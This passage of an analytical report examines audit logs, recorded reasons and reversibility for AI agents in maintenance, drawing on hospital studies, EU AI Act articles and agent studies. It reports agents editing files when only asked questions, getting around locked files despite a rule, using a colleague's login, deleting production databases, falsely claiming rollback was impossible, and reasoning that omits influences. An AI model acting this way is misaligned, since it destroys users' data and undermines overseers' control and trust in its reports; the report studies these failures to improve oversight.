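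*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 approaches to logging. They commonly record inputs, results and timings, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Wang and colleagues explain that a program can observe a call and its reply directly, whereas someone has to deliberately link a permission to an action. A typical log would therefore probably show that the agent reserved 2 bearings, but might not show which rule allowed it.

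Recorded runs from agent tests have a similar gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined three collections of them. The share of runs or records with an approval before the agent changed something was 0% in one collection, 0.6% (3 of 483) in another and 52.5% (1,039 of 1,980) in the third. Approvals were missing partly because many of the tests never gave a user the chance to reply to the agent's proposal. All three collections had only the order of the calls, without real timestamps. They are research collections, so the figures don't describe company logs, but an engineer couldn't use them to test whether audit software detects a late approval.

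Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, studied the code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files, and found no structured audit trail of actions. Seventeen files dealt with human approval, but only one was in the module intended for it. The framework had a standard way to report events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote their own log messages. With code spread out like this, a programmer can easily add a new tool and forget to log its approvals. The study covers only one framework, which was not built for industrial maintenance.

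Shah and Kathrotia tested which details help find the cause of a failure. They created 240 runs and planted a fault, such as the reuse of an old approval, in half of them.

| Log | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, a common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

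They planted the kinds of fault that their format was designed to catch, so its high score is unsurprising. Removing fields gave a more useful result. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approvals and the identifiers that tie a rollback to the model server's stored state instead lowered it to 65.0%. So in the pump's record, the link from the reservation to the reading from sensor V-4 is probably more useful than another page of the model's text.

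### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave fields out. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the record of an action averaged 711 bytes. An agent making 12 writes a minute, day and night, would produce about 6.3 million records a year, or 4.5 gigabytes. The pump entries would be somewhat larger because they contain full arguments, whereas Shah and Kathrotia's records are mainly identifiers and hashes.

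Ten seconds of raw vibration data, at 25,600 samples per second and 2 bytes per sample, would fill 512,000 bytes, about 720 times the size of an average action record. An engineer may need that signal to recognise a loose sensor, so the plant could save it separately for each alarm that leads to an action and put only its location and hash in the log.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. A detailed log might reveal production rates, machine settings and suppliers' prices to an outside auditor or a software vendor. Replacing a value with an ordinary hash doesn't always hide it. A pump has only 101 whole-number speed settings from 0% to 100%, so anyone could hash them all and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a restricted or encrypted store for full text. An outsider can't test keyed hashes in this way without the secret key. The plant's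 engineers would need to read the pump's speed during an incident, so the speed itself belongs in the restricted store, not only a hash of it.

The log also shows when each technician accepted a job, reached the pump and returned a part. A supervisor could use these times to compare how fast technicians work, which may discourage them from recording their hours and parts accurately. The plant could replace names with staff codes, store the key to the codes separately, and limit who may use it.

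*aiAuthZ* reconciles deleting personal details later with never editing the log. It encrypts the sensitive content and calculates the chain from a hash of it. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted content, adds an entry recording the erasure, and can still verify the chain. If the erased content was short, someone could still work it out from the hash. With 40 technicians on the staff, for example, they could hash all 40 names and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the name before hashing it, and erase that value along with the encrypted content.

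## Studies of whether recorded reasons are accurate

A log that nobody has altered can still contain a wrong reason. A planner in a hurry may wrongly record "duplicate" as the reason for cancelling the pump order, and the hash chain will preserve that mistake. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing the recorded reasons with other evidence about the same cases. Researchers have done this mainly in hospitals, where clinicians cancel orders on a screen much as planners do and the patient's chart gives a separate account of what happened.

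### Cancelled prescriptions compared with patients' charts

Abraham (2020), in *An Etiology for Medication Ordering Errors in CPOE Systems*, studied a 495-bed teaching hospital whose ordering software has a "void" function. Clinicians use it to withdraw a medication order placed by mistake and pick the type of mistake from a menu. Over 16 months, the researchers received an email about each void. They reviewed the charts for all 1,074 voided orders and contacted the clinicians involved, about a third of whom responded.

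Chart review confirmed that 842 of the orders (78%) were mistakes. In 80.3% of these, the code the clinician had picked matched the chart.

| Type of mistake | Picked by the clinician | Found in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 434 | 423 |
| Wrong dose, route, schedule or strength | 173 | 189 |
| Wrong patient | 94 | 94 |
| Wrong hospital visit | 23 | 11 |
| Wrong ordering physician | 8 | Not a category |
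| Wrong drug | None listed | 56 |
| Not clinically appropriate | None listed | 64 |
| Other | 110 | 5 |

The large "other" figure suggests the menu was part of the problem. The charts showed 120 orders for a wrong or inappropriate drug, and neither type of error appears among the codes clinicians picked. If the menu had no code for these errors, they would account for most of the roughly 166 mismatches. But Abraham's introduction mentions "wrong drug" as something clinicians can report, so the option may have existed without anyone choosing it.

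Matching totals can also hide errors. Both columns show 94 orders for the wrong patient, but they may not be the same orders. A manager who only wants to know which mistakes are common could rely on most of these totals, but an investigator looking into one order would have about a 1 in 5 chance of being misled.

According to the charts, the other 232 voided orders were not mistakes. Some clinicians told the interviewers that they had placed orders only to learn whether a patient's insurance covered the drug. A planner might similarly open a work order to see whether the parts are available and then cancel it, so counting every cancellation as an error would overstate the number of errors.

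The setting resembles the pump order in two ways. Staff withdrew half of the mistaken orders within 23 minutes, and in 60% of cases the person who withdrew the order had also placed it. But the hospital had emailed instructions on voiding to everyone who could place orders, and the researchers followed up each void. The instructions and follow-up may have made people more careful than they would be in a plant where nobody checks.

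### Codes that promise an action

Some codes describe what a person intends to do next, so they can be accurate when chosen but false a week later. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined warnings that two drugs may interact. A doctor who overrode a serious warning had to choose a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". The researchers reviewed 496 overrides from 36 primary care practices, judged 338 of them medically appropriate, and searched those patients' charts for the promised action.

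Doctors promised monitoring in 121 entries, and the charts showed that it took place in 43 of those cases (35.5%). Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases (60%). The code "patient has already tolerated combination", which describes the past, was accurate more often, in 63 of 78 cases (81%).

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. The researchers also set a deadline for each test, so a blood test in the fourth week could count as missing if the limit was three weeks. Even so, a plant would do well to avoid codes such as "will reinspect sensor". The planner could instead open an inspection order and link it to the cancelled one, so that a reviewer could see whether anyone had completed the inspection.

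### Why people pick the wrong code

For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected a year of the same kind of data from 10 American healthcare organisations. Clinicians had overridden 2.8 million interaction warnings and given about 2.0 million coded reasons. The researchers didn't compare the reasons with charts, so they couldn't calculate the share that was correct. But 84,911 of the reasons (4.2%) had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". The 4.2% is a minimum error rate, because a relevant code can also be wrong.

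Many sites used one list of reasons for every kind of medication warning, in some cases because their software didn't allow separate lists. The lists had between 3 and 100 entries. Wright and colleagues suggest that people given a long list may pick the top entry or a random one to get on with the order.

Mistakes in choosing a code can distort a manager's figures more when they favour the top entry in the list than when they are random. Suppose planners cancel 100 orders, 30 of them because of a false reading, and choose 1 code in 5 without thinking, whatever the real reason. If the 20 careless choices are spread evenly over six codes, the report will show about 27 false readings, close to the true 30. If "false reading" is at the top of the list and planners choose it all 20 times, the report will show 44, and the manager might replace sensors that work.

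A short list can fail too if the right option is missing. In Wright and colleagues' data, the most common type of reason was a promise to monitor or take precautions, yet only 5 of the 10 sites offered it. At the other sites, clinicians who intended to do this had to choose another reason or, where the software allowed it, none.

In *Cancel WO at status other than WAPPR*, a discussion among Maximo users, one user complains that colleagues close invalid work orders instead of cancelling them, because "cancelled" is usually missing from the list they see. Training has not solved the problem, and the jobs now appear in the records as if somebody had carried them out. Another user, Herron, replies that the option is available until work starts, but technicians at his site don't have permission to use it. The site therefore created a "NOTDONE" status for jobs that they receive but don't carry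 out. He adds that the records are reliable only if everyone follows the plan. This is an anecdote from two sites, but it shows how a missing option can cause invalid work orders to be counted as completed repairs.

When a rule requires people to give a reason, catch-all codes let them comply without explaining anything. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overridden warnings at two Saudi hospitals. In 43% of cases the recorded reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the warning. In another 38% it was "no overridden reason selected", which was an option on the menu.

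Asking for free text doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clinicians at the Saudi hospitals typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In the study by Slight and colleagues, clinicians who chose the "other" code explained why in only 18 of 98 cases. For most of the unexplained cases, the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes, which suggests that clinicians often had a reason but didn't type it.

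Time pressure makes these problems worse. The Saudi software produced 323 warnings for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients, so a doctor who stopped to consider each reason would have had little time for anything else. Planners cancel orders far less often, so they should have more time to choose a reason. But an agent that opened unnecessary orders on every false alarm could create the same pressure, and the person cancelling them would have less and less incentive to choose reasons carefully.

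### Codes in maintenance records

Maintenance researchers have long complained about coded fields, mostly those for failures and repairs. According to *Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis*, past work orders often have missing or incorrect entries for the failure mode, the maintenance action and the order's status. An incorrect status matters most here because the status distinguishes a cancelled order from a finished one.

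Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, give examples of maintenance records with wrong codes. In one, a technician wrote "Clear blocked piping/pump", but the failure mode is "unknown". In another, a repair to a leaking safety valve is coded as preventive maintenance. In both cases, a reader can work out the right code from the description.

Recent work describes the same faults. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) examines 16,316 records in which some codes are missing and others conflict with the accompanying text. *Plant Memory* (2026) uses a month of SAP data from a rice-processing plant, where similar bearing and belt replacements are labelled "preventive" in some orders and "corrective" in others, and root causes are mostly missing. Some of the plant's reservation records have a cost centre but no order number, so an agent that cancelled an order and then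 searched for leftover reservations by order number would miss them.

*Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* links many errors to a mismatch between the fixed categories and what the technician needs to express, so an error doesn't necessarily mean the technician was careless. *The record is part of the task* (2026) describes maintenance text as terse and written under time pressure, and warns that poor records often make later analyses less accurate without anyone noticing.

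These examples show what goes wrong but not how often a maintenance code is false. Nobody seems to have published a study that checks cancellation codes in a maintenance system the way Abraham checked voided prescriptions.

### Reasons that a model gives

A language model's explanation of its action is itself generated text, and it may not give the real cause. For example, a model may write "I ordered the repair because sensor V-4 exceeded its limit" when something else in its input determined the order.

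*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Even so, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, a reviewer can't conclude that the influence was absent.

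Other research compares what an agent did with what its user had authorised. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. A language model, the auditor, then continued the session by playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested three models as the agent (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in three scenarios per session, for a total of 900 audits.

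A second model then judged what the agent did after the cut. Its instructions were to restate the user's request narrowly, list any limits and earlier approvals, and sort each action into requested work, necessary side effects and unrequested extras. A reviewer of the pump log could use the same method to decide whether rule 7 covered the purchase of a seal.

In the scenario most relevant to authority, the simulated user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?" The agent should have answered without changing anything. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen its way of handling failures and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with the criticism and edited three files, adding a change the user had never mentioned.

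Some of these edits were trivial. A person who checked 10 of the audits disagreed with the judging model on 3, because the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program. Lim and Neo still counted such edits because their rule covered any edit. Excluding harmless edits would leave a little over half of the flagged cases, though an estimate from 10 audits is very rough.

A pump agent could make the same mistake by opening a work order when an engineer asks, "Could we fit new bearings today?" The log might then record the trigger as "person's request" and the authority as "person's approval". Software could confirm that the engineer sent a message just before the order, but only somebody who read the message would see that it was a question. The log therefore needs to include the engineer's exact words as well as these codes.

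In the second scenario, a file that the agent needed to edit was locked. The agents got around the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Many may have mistaken the lock for a technical fault, because when Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing locked files, Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely. Kimi still did it in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule a hard constraint and then concluded, "I need to work around it."

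The third scenario shows that even a record of an event can be misleading. The agent's own login stopped working while a colleague's was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and in some others they never came across it. In one case, DeepSeek submitted work under the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission, it used the colleague's login again to do so. An event log would attribute both the submission and the withdrawal to the colleague, who had done neither. A plant can prevent this by giving the agent its own login and keeping other people's out of its reach.

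All three rates come from situations that the researchers designed to tempt the agents, using simulated tool results, so the rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The auditor and the judge were both versions of DeepSeek, which may have affected the DeepSeek agent's scores. About 7 in 10 audits received the lowest score on a general scale from 1 to 10 for overstepping.

### What a reviewer can check

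These results support taking the code from a recorded event wherever one exists. If the log gives the trigger as "alarm" and refers to entry 101, a reviewer can look up the entry, compare it with the sensor's history and determine whether the code is right. If the agent writes the reason itself, the reviewer can check the facts in it, such as whether V-4 read 9.2 mm/s, but not whether that reading led to the decision.

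A reason code entered by a human planner is also a self-report, but a colleague can question the planner and may learn something that was never recorded. An agent asked the next day will produce a new explanation from the records it is given, and this may be no more accurate than the first.

The strongest argument for keeping the agent's explanations is that they help a reviewer decide where to look. Lim and Neo could tell from Kimi's written reasoning that it had recognised a message as a question but still thought it might be "inviting a solution". A list of file changes would not have shown that. In the pump case, an explanation that mentions V-4 would lead the engineer to check that sensor first, and she would lose only a few minutes if the explanation were wrong.

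An agent's wording can also hide a problem. GPT-5.6 Terra removed a deliberate lock and described this as restoring its permission to write. Lim and Neo point out that a user would take this for a routine repair. A reviewer should therefore use the explanation to choose which entries to read, and base the finding on the entries.

An engineer can also test an explanation by experiment. The log contains a copy of the text that the model received, so on a test system she can change the vibration reading from 9.2 to 5.0 mm/s, leave everything else the same and run the agent again. If it still orders the repair, the reading was not the deciding factor. She needs to use the same version of the model, and she should run the original and changed texts several times each, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

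Of the hospital figures, Abraham's 80% is the better starting point for a plant, because voiding a prescription is the closest match to cancelling a work order. In both cases someone withdraws an instruction and picks a cause from a menu. Overriding a warning is a weaker match because doctors do it so often. Many plants probably do worse than 80%, since their staff may have had no training in the codes and technicians don't face the same professional consequences as doctors for a poor record. On the other hand, a plant can write a short list of causes that fits its own cancellations.

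Like a clinician, an agent choosing a reason from a fixed list may not find the right one. If the list has no entry for a loose sensor, the agent has to choose another entry, however well it understood the situation.

A plant can check the accuracy of its own recorded reasons with little work. An engineer could take 50 cancelled orders at random and compare each code with the inspection notes, the sensor's history and any later repair. If 40 codes were right, the share of correct codes across all cancelled orders would probably be between 67% and 89%. It would also help to record which wrong codes people chose. Many wrong uses of "other" would suggest that the list lacks an option, and many wrong uses of the first entry would suggest that people aren't reading the list.

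## Case reports: what could be reversed and what the records showed

Researchers who test agents usually introduce the fault themselves, so their results don't show how well people recover from an unexpected mistake. Case reports can show this, although their writers often have a stake in who gets the blame. In two widely reported cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. Neither company runs an industrial plant, but both had to work out what they could restore and why the agent had acted.

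### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a Replit agent that builds apps from typed requests. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did so during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing without approval.

According to SaaStr, the agent could access the production database, which holds the real data, while it was doing development work. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the preview and development versions of the app shared one database. They had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the warnings didn't change its permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a planning-only mode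 for the agent.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that it had worked. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesperson credited saved checkpoints in a statement to IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* Both could be true, since Lemkin may have had to choose the checkpoint himself. None of these accounts gives a recovery time, but Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the successful rollback are both dated 18 July 2025.

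He could have checked the agent's claim quickly. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated", and Replit changed the agent so that it searches the documentation first. If the pump agent reported that nobody could release the 2 bearings, the planner should likewise read the manual or try the release herself before buying more.

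The rollback described in Replit's guide discarded everything after the checkpoint, including people's own edits. It also rolled back the agent's conversation, which might be the best evidence of what went wrong, so anyone investigating a mistake should save a copy of the conversation before restoring anything.

Replit has since changed its rules and says that checkpoint rollback never affects the production database. The owner can restore that database to any second within a set period, which is 7 days by default. Users can shorten the period to as little as 6 hours or turn the feature off, and customers on the larger plans can extend it to 28 days. After a restore, they can go back further but not forward again, so they could lose good data by mistyping the time. Seven days is ample for a missing database because people notice the loss at once. Two bearings still reserved for a cancelled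 order could go unnoticed for longer, and few managers would restore a whole database to release them.

The cause is unclear from the public record. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what he had asked for just before the deletion. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. With a complete log, outsiders could check whether the queries came back empty and what command the agent ran next, but not whether it had panicked.

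### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion of the company's production database to Friday 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone had recovered the data. The coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system. When it met a login that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took one call and nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

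The agent got its authority from a token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an employee named Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account and accepts that Railway's steps for creating a token made the broadest choice the easiest one.

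Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token existed. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab describes narrower ones, including a single-project token that the user can limit to one environment, such as staging. A staging-only token would presumably have kept the agent out of production. But these tokens limit where the holder can act, not which operations it can perform, so Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have made a token only for domain operations. A plant should check for both kinds of limit, because a token that works only in the main store could still let an agent delete that store's records.

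PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, the rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

On Sunday, Crane announced that the deleted data had been restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, but counts from when his team connected with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

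The repair took 30 minutes, but Crane's customers went roughly two days, from Friday afternoon to Sunday, without complete records. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within 10 minutes of the deletion and received a shocked reply. Most of the delay apparently came from finding someone who knew that another copy existed and could restore it. A plant could shorten such a delay by listing in advance whom to call at each supplier and by practising a restore.

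That copy existed because Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. The backups PocketOS could see seemed to have disappeared along with the volume. Crane blamed Railway for storing them in the same place as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" on screen. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway used.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted immediately. An engineer who labels a plant's tools as reversible or not therefore has to test each route to an action, because the programming interface may lack a protection that the screen has. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface and to the deletion of backups. Even 48 hours may be too short for a plant without weekend staff, since the first person in at 8 a.m. on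 Monday would find a deletion made at 4 p.m. on Friday 64 hours after it happened.

Restoring the data didn't undo everything. The rental firms had spent a Saturday on emergency paperwork. If they had also entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy, somebody had to merge those with the recovered data. Before the recovery, the payment company was still billing customers whose accounts no longer existed, and Crane expected to spend weeks matching those customers to the missing accounts. The published reports don't show how much of that work remained afterwards.

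The records show what happened much more clearly than why. Crane and Abdelwahab both published the command, and they agree on the token and its source. But Abdelwahab says the interface treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script, so a Railway log would probably show a valid token, but not that an agent held it or that Crane had meant it for domains. Giving each agent a separate token, and recording the token's purpose with it, would have supplied both missing facts.

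When Crane asked the agent for a reason, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* more cautiously notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and can favor answers that please the user. An angry question may well produce an apology whatever caused the deletion. A reviewer can check some of the facts in the agent's explanation, as with other reasons that models give. The project's settings would show whether a rule against destructive commands existed, and a log of tool calls would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but neither would show that it had guessed.

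Even a correct incident record can go out of date. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" and no recovery, whereas the AI Incident Database records that Railway helped recover data. The loss lasted about two days, so a count of permanent losses based on the OECD summary alone would wrongly include it.

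### A sorting line built by agents

*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that comes closer to industrial work, in which agents wrote the control program for a small sorting workstation at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The workstation had a conveyor, a robot arm, a camera, several storage places and two light sensors, one where the camera inspects items and one where the robot picks them up. One agent handled the robot, one handled the camera and one coordinated the other two. All three used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A person supplied a file describing the task, equipment and limits, and ChatGPT passed requests between that person and the coordinating agent.

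The agents built three versions. The first stored 5-centimetre blocks in order of arrival, regardless of colour. The second used the camera to sort items by shape or colour, and the third picked up cubes and let everything else pass. Once installed, each program ran on a small computer beside the line, following fixed logic without calling a language model for each movement. Video frames, task records and logs show all three working. Liu and colleagues offer this as evidence that the approach is feasible, but don't report how often the line sorted correctly.

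The instructions clearly assigned robot operations to the robot agent, but the coordinating agent wrote the robot's motion code itself and handed the job over only after a reminder. The robot agent started without the robot's official identifier and made one up, which a later handover corrected. In a plant, a made-up identifier could result in a log entry for the wrong pump.

No data needed restoring, so recovery meant repairing code or restarting the line. In one case, the program rejected messages from the sensor and conveyor module as corrupted. The coordinating agent suspected the communication settings, but when someone asked it to inspect the bytes, it found that the program was reading only 5 bytes of a 6-byte reply and fixed the error. In another case, the program stopped the conveyor when storage was full, and an operator cleared the problem and restarted it by hand. Liu and colleagues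 don't give recovery times.

They did compare the programs closely enough to find choices that the records don't explain:

| Version | What the program does while the robot moves | How it handles full storage |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | Waits for the robot | The coordinating program stops the conveyor until an operator steps in |
| By shape or colour | Keeps reading both sensors | The robot's program refuses the placement |
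| Cubes only | Waits for the robot | The robot's program refuses the placement |

The choice in the middle column can matter because a program that waits for the robot may not detect an item reaching a sensor. The agents may have had a good reason to change it twice, or they may equally have written each version from scratch and happened to choose differently. Liu and colleagues couldn't establish which requirement had led to either change, even though they had the configuration files, the code, the logs and the agents' messages.

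One of the agents' reports also concluded, without anyone having checked, that the program could stop reading the sensors during image recognition and miss nothing, because the program had already told the conveyor to stop. The code shows only the order of the commands. If the belt ran at 10 centimetres per second and took half a second to respond, it would carry an item another 5 centimetres, the full width of a block. An audit record that contained the stop command and its time would not show whether the belt had stopped.

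Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent should separate what the task requires from its own choices. If the program must keep monitoring the sensors, the agent should record that requirement and how the design meets it. If the task leaves a choice open, the agent should record its assumption. For the pump, the entry for the speed change might read "required: reduce load on the bearing; assumed: 80% is low enough". An engineer could then compare the requirement with the plant's rules and test the assumption on the pump, without having to trust the agent's account of its own thinking. Someone who later changed 80% to 90% would also know that the new speed must still reduce the load on the bearing.

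### Which mistakes become public

None of these cases involves a mistaken work order, purchase or machine setting in a working plant. The two deletions show that an agent with valid access can destroy live data in seconds, and that the first answer about whether the data can be recovered may be wrong. In one respect these were easy recoveries, because a provider had kept another copy of the lost data. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells rollback software, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to reverse. An order for a seal that has already shipped is also harder to reverse.

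Two cases are not enough to estimate how often agents make such mistakes. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the occasions on which an agent could have deleted a database, and nobody has published one. The cases that reach the press are also unusual. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment when it failed, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. The attention may have helped Crane get his data back, so a company that complained only through a support form might wait longer.

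Selection also distorts which mistakes seem common. Suppose that in one year agents delete 10 databases and leave 1,000 stock reservations in place for cancelled orders. If 5 of the deletions and 1 of the leftover reservations become public, a reader will see five times as many deletions, although leftover reservations are 100 times as common. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, because a missing database stops a business within minutes, whereas a bearing still reserved for a cancelled order looks like ordinary low stock.

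A plant can measure how often its own cancelled orders leave a reservation behind, because it knows how many orders its agents opened and how many of those it cancelled. If an engineer checks a random sample of 200 cancelled orders and finds that 6 left a reservation behind, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The check would take an afternoon, and she would learn more about her own stockroom from it than from reports of deleted databases, however many she read.

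## Laws and official guidance on stopping, logging and giving reasons

A plant can decide how long to keep the record of a cancelled order and whether to ask for a reason, unless the law sets these requirements. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation deal most directly with stopping and logging, but the relevant parts of both had not yet taken effect in December 2026. Medicine manufacturers, by contrast, have had to follow audit-trail rules since the 1990s.

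### The AI Act's postponed dates

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and these duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on a further extension.

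A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly. Vendors often replace the language model behind an agent, and the Omnibus doesn't settle whether this counts as a significant change. But if the new model responds differently to the same alarm, it would be hard to argue that the system's design is the same.

### What a high-risk system must record and allow

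The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, these logs should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a plant.

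The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log could therefore comply and still omit fields that a reviewer of the pump order would want, such as the exact arguments of each tool call or the rule that authorised the call. Article 12 also does not require the log to record a reason.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

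For the pump agent, "reverse the output" in Article 14 could mean only that the planner can cancel the work order. The article doesn't mention the reservation, the technician or the seal. A stop button that halted the agent and left the pump at 80% might also comply, since a slow pump is usually safe. In the terms used for the pump example, Article 14 requires something like revocation and cancellation but doesn't clearly require compensation.

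Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor may control most of the log, and the plant would need a contract that gives it access. Six months may also be too short for finding residue. If the store counts its stock once a year, a storekeeper could discover, after the log has been deleted, that two bearings are still reserved for an order cancelled nine months earlier.

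Article 86 of the Act gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain what part a high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not help an engineer who wanted to know why an agent had slowed a pump at a waterworks.

The Omnibus left the wording of these articles unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit some of the duties for AI in certain products if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection.

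### Whether the pump agent is high-risk

The pump agent mostly does office work, such as opening an order and reserving bearings. If it counts as high-risk, it will most likely be under Annex III, which includes safety components used in running critical infrastructure, namely road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This category excludes a pump in a biscuit factory but may include the same pump in a waterworks.

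An agent isn't high-risk just because it works in a waterworks. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category "a narrow gateway" and says a system must meet several conditions at once, including that its provider intends it as a safety component. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, adds that the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and that functions that only inform people or optimise operations don't count.

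These readings come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's draft examples for infrastructure include several close to the pump:

- Software that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance is not a safety component, because it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can run safely without it.
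- A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline doesn't directly control safety functions, and the existing safety systems work independently of it.
- An AI system used as a pressure sensor in the drinking-water supply is a safety component.
- A system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights has a direct effect on safety, whereas a traffic-analysis platform that doesn't directly trigger changes has none.

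By these examples, an agent that only ordered the repair would probably not be high-risk, even in a waterworks. The speed command is harder to classify because the agent slows the pump to protect it, and the Omnibus defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety "of persons or property". A failing bearing can wreck a pump, so an authority could regard the slowdown as a safety function. The vendor might reply that the pump already has a separate vibration cut-out and that the agent only makes operation smoother.

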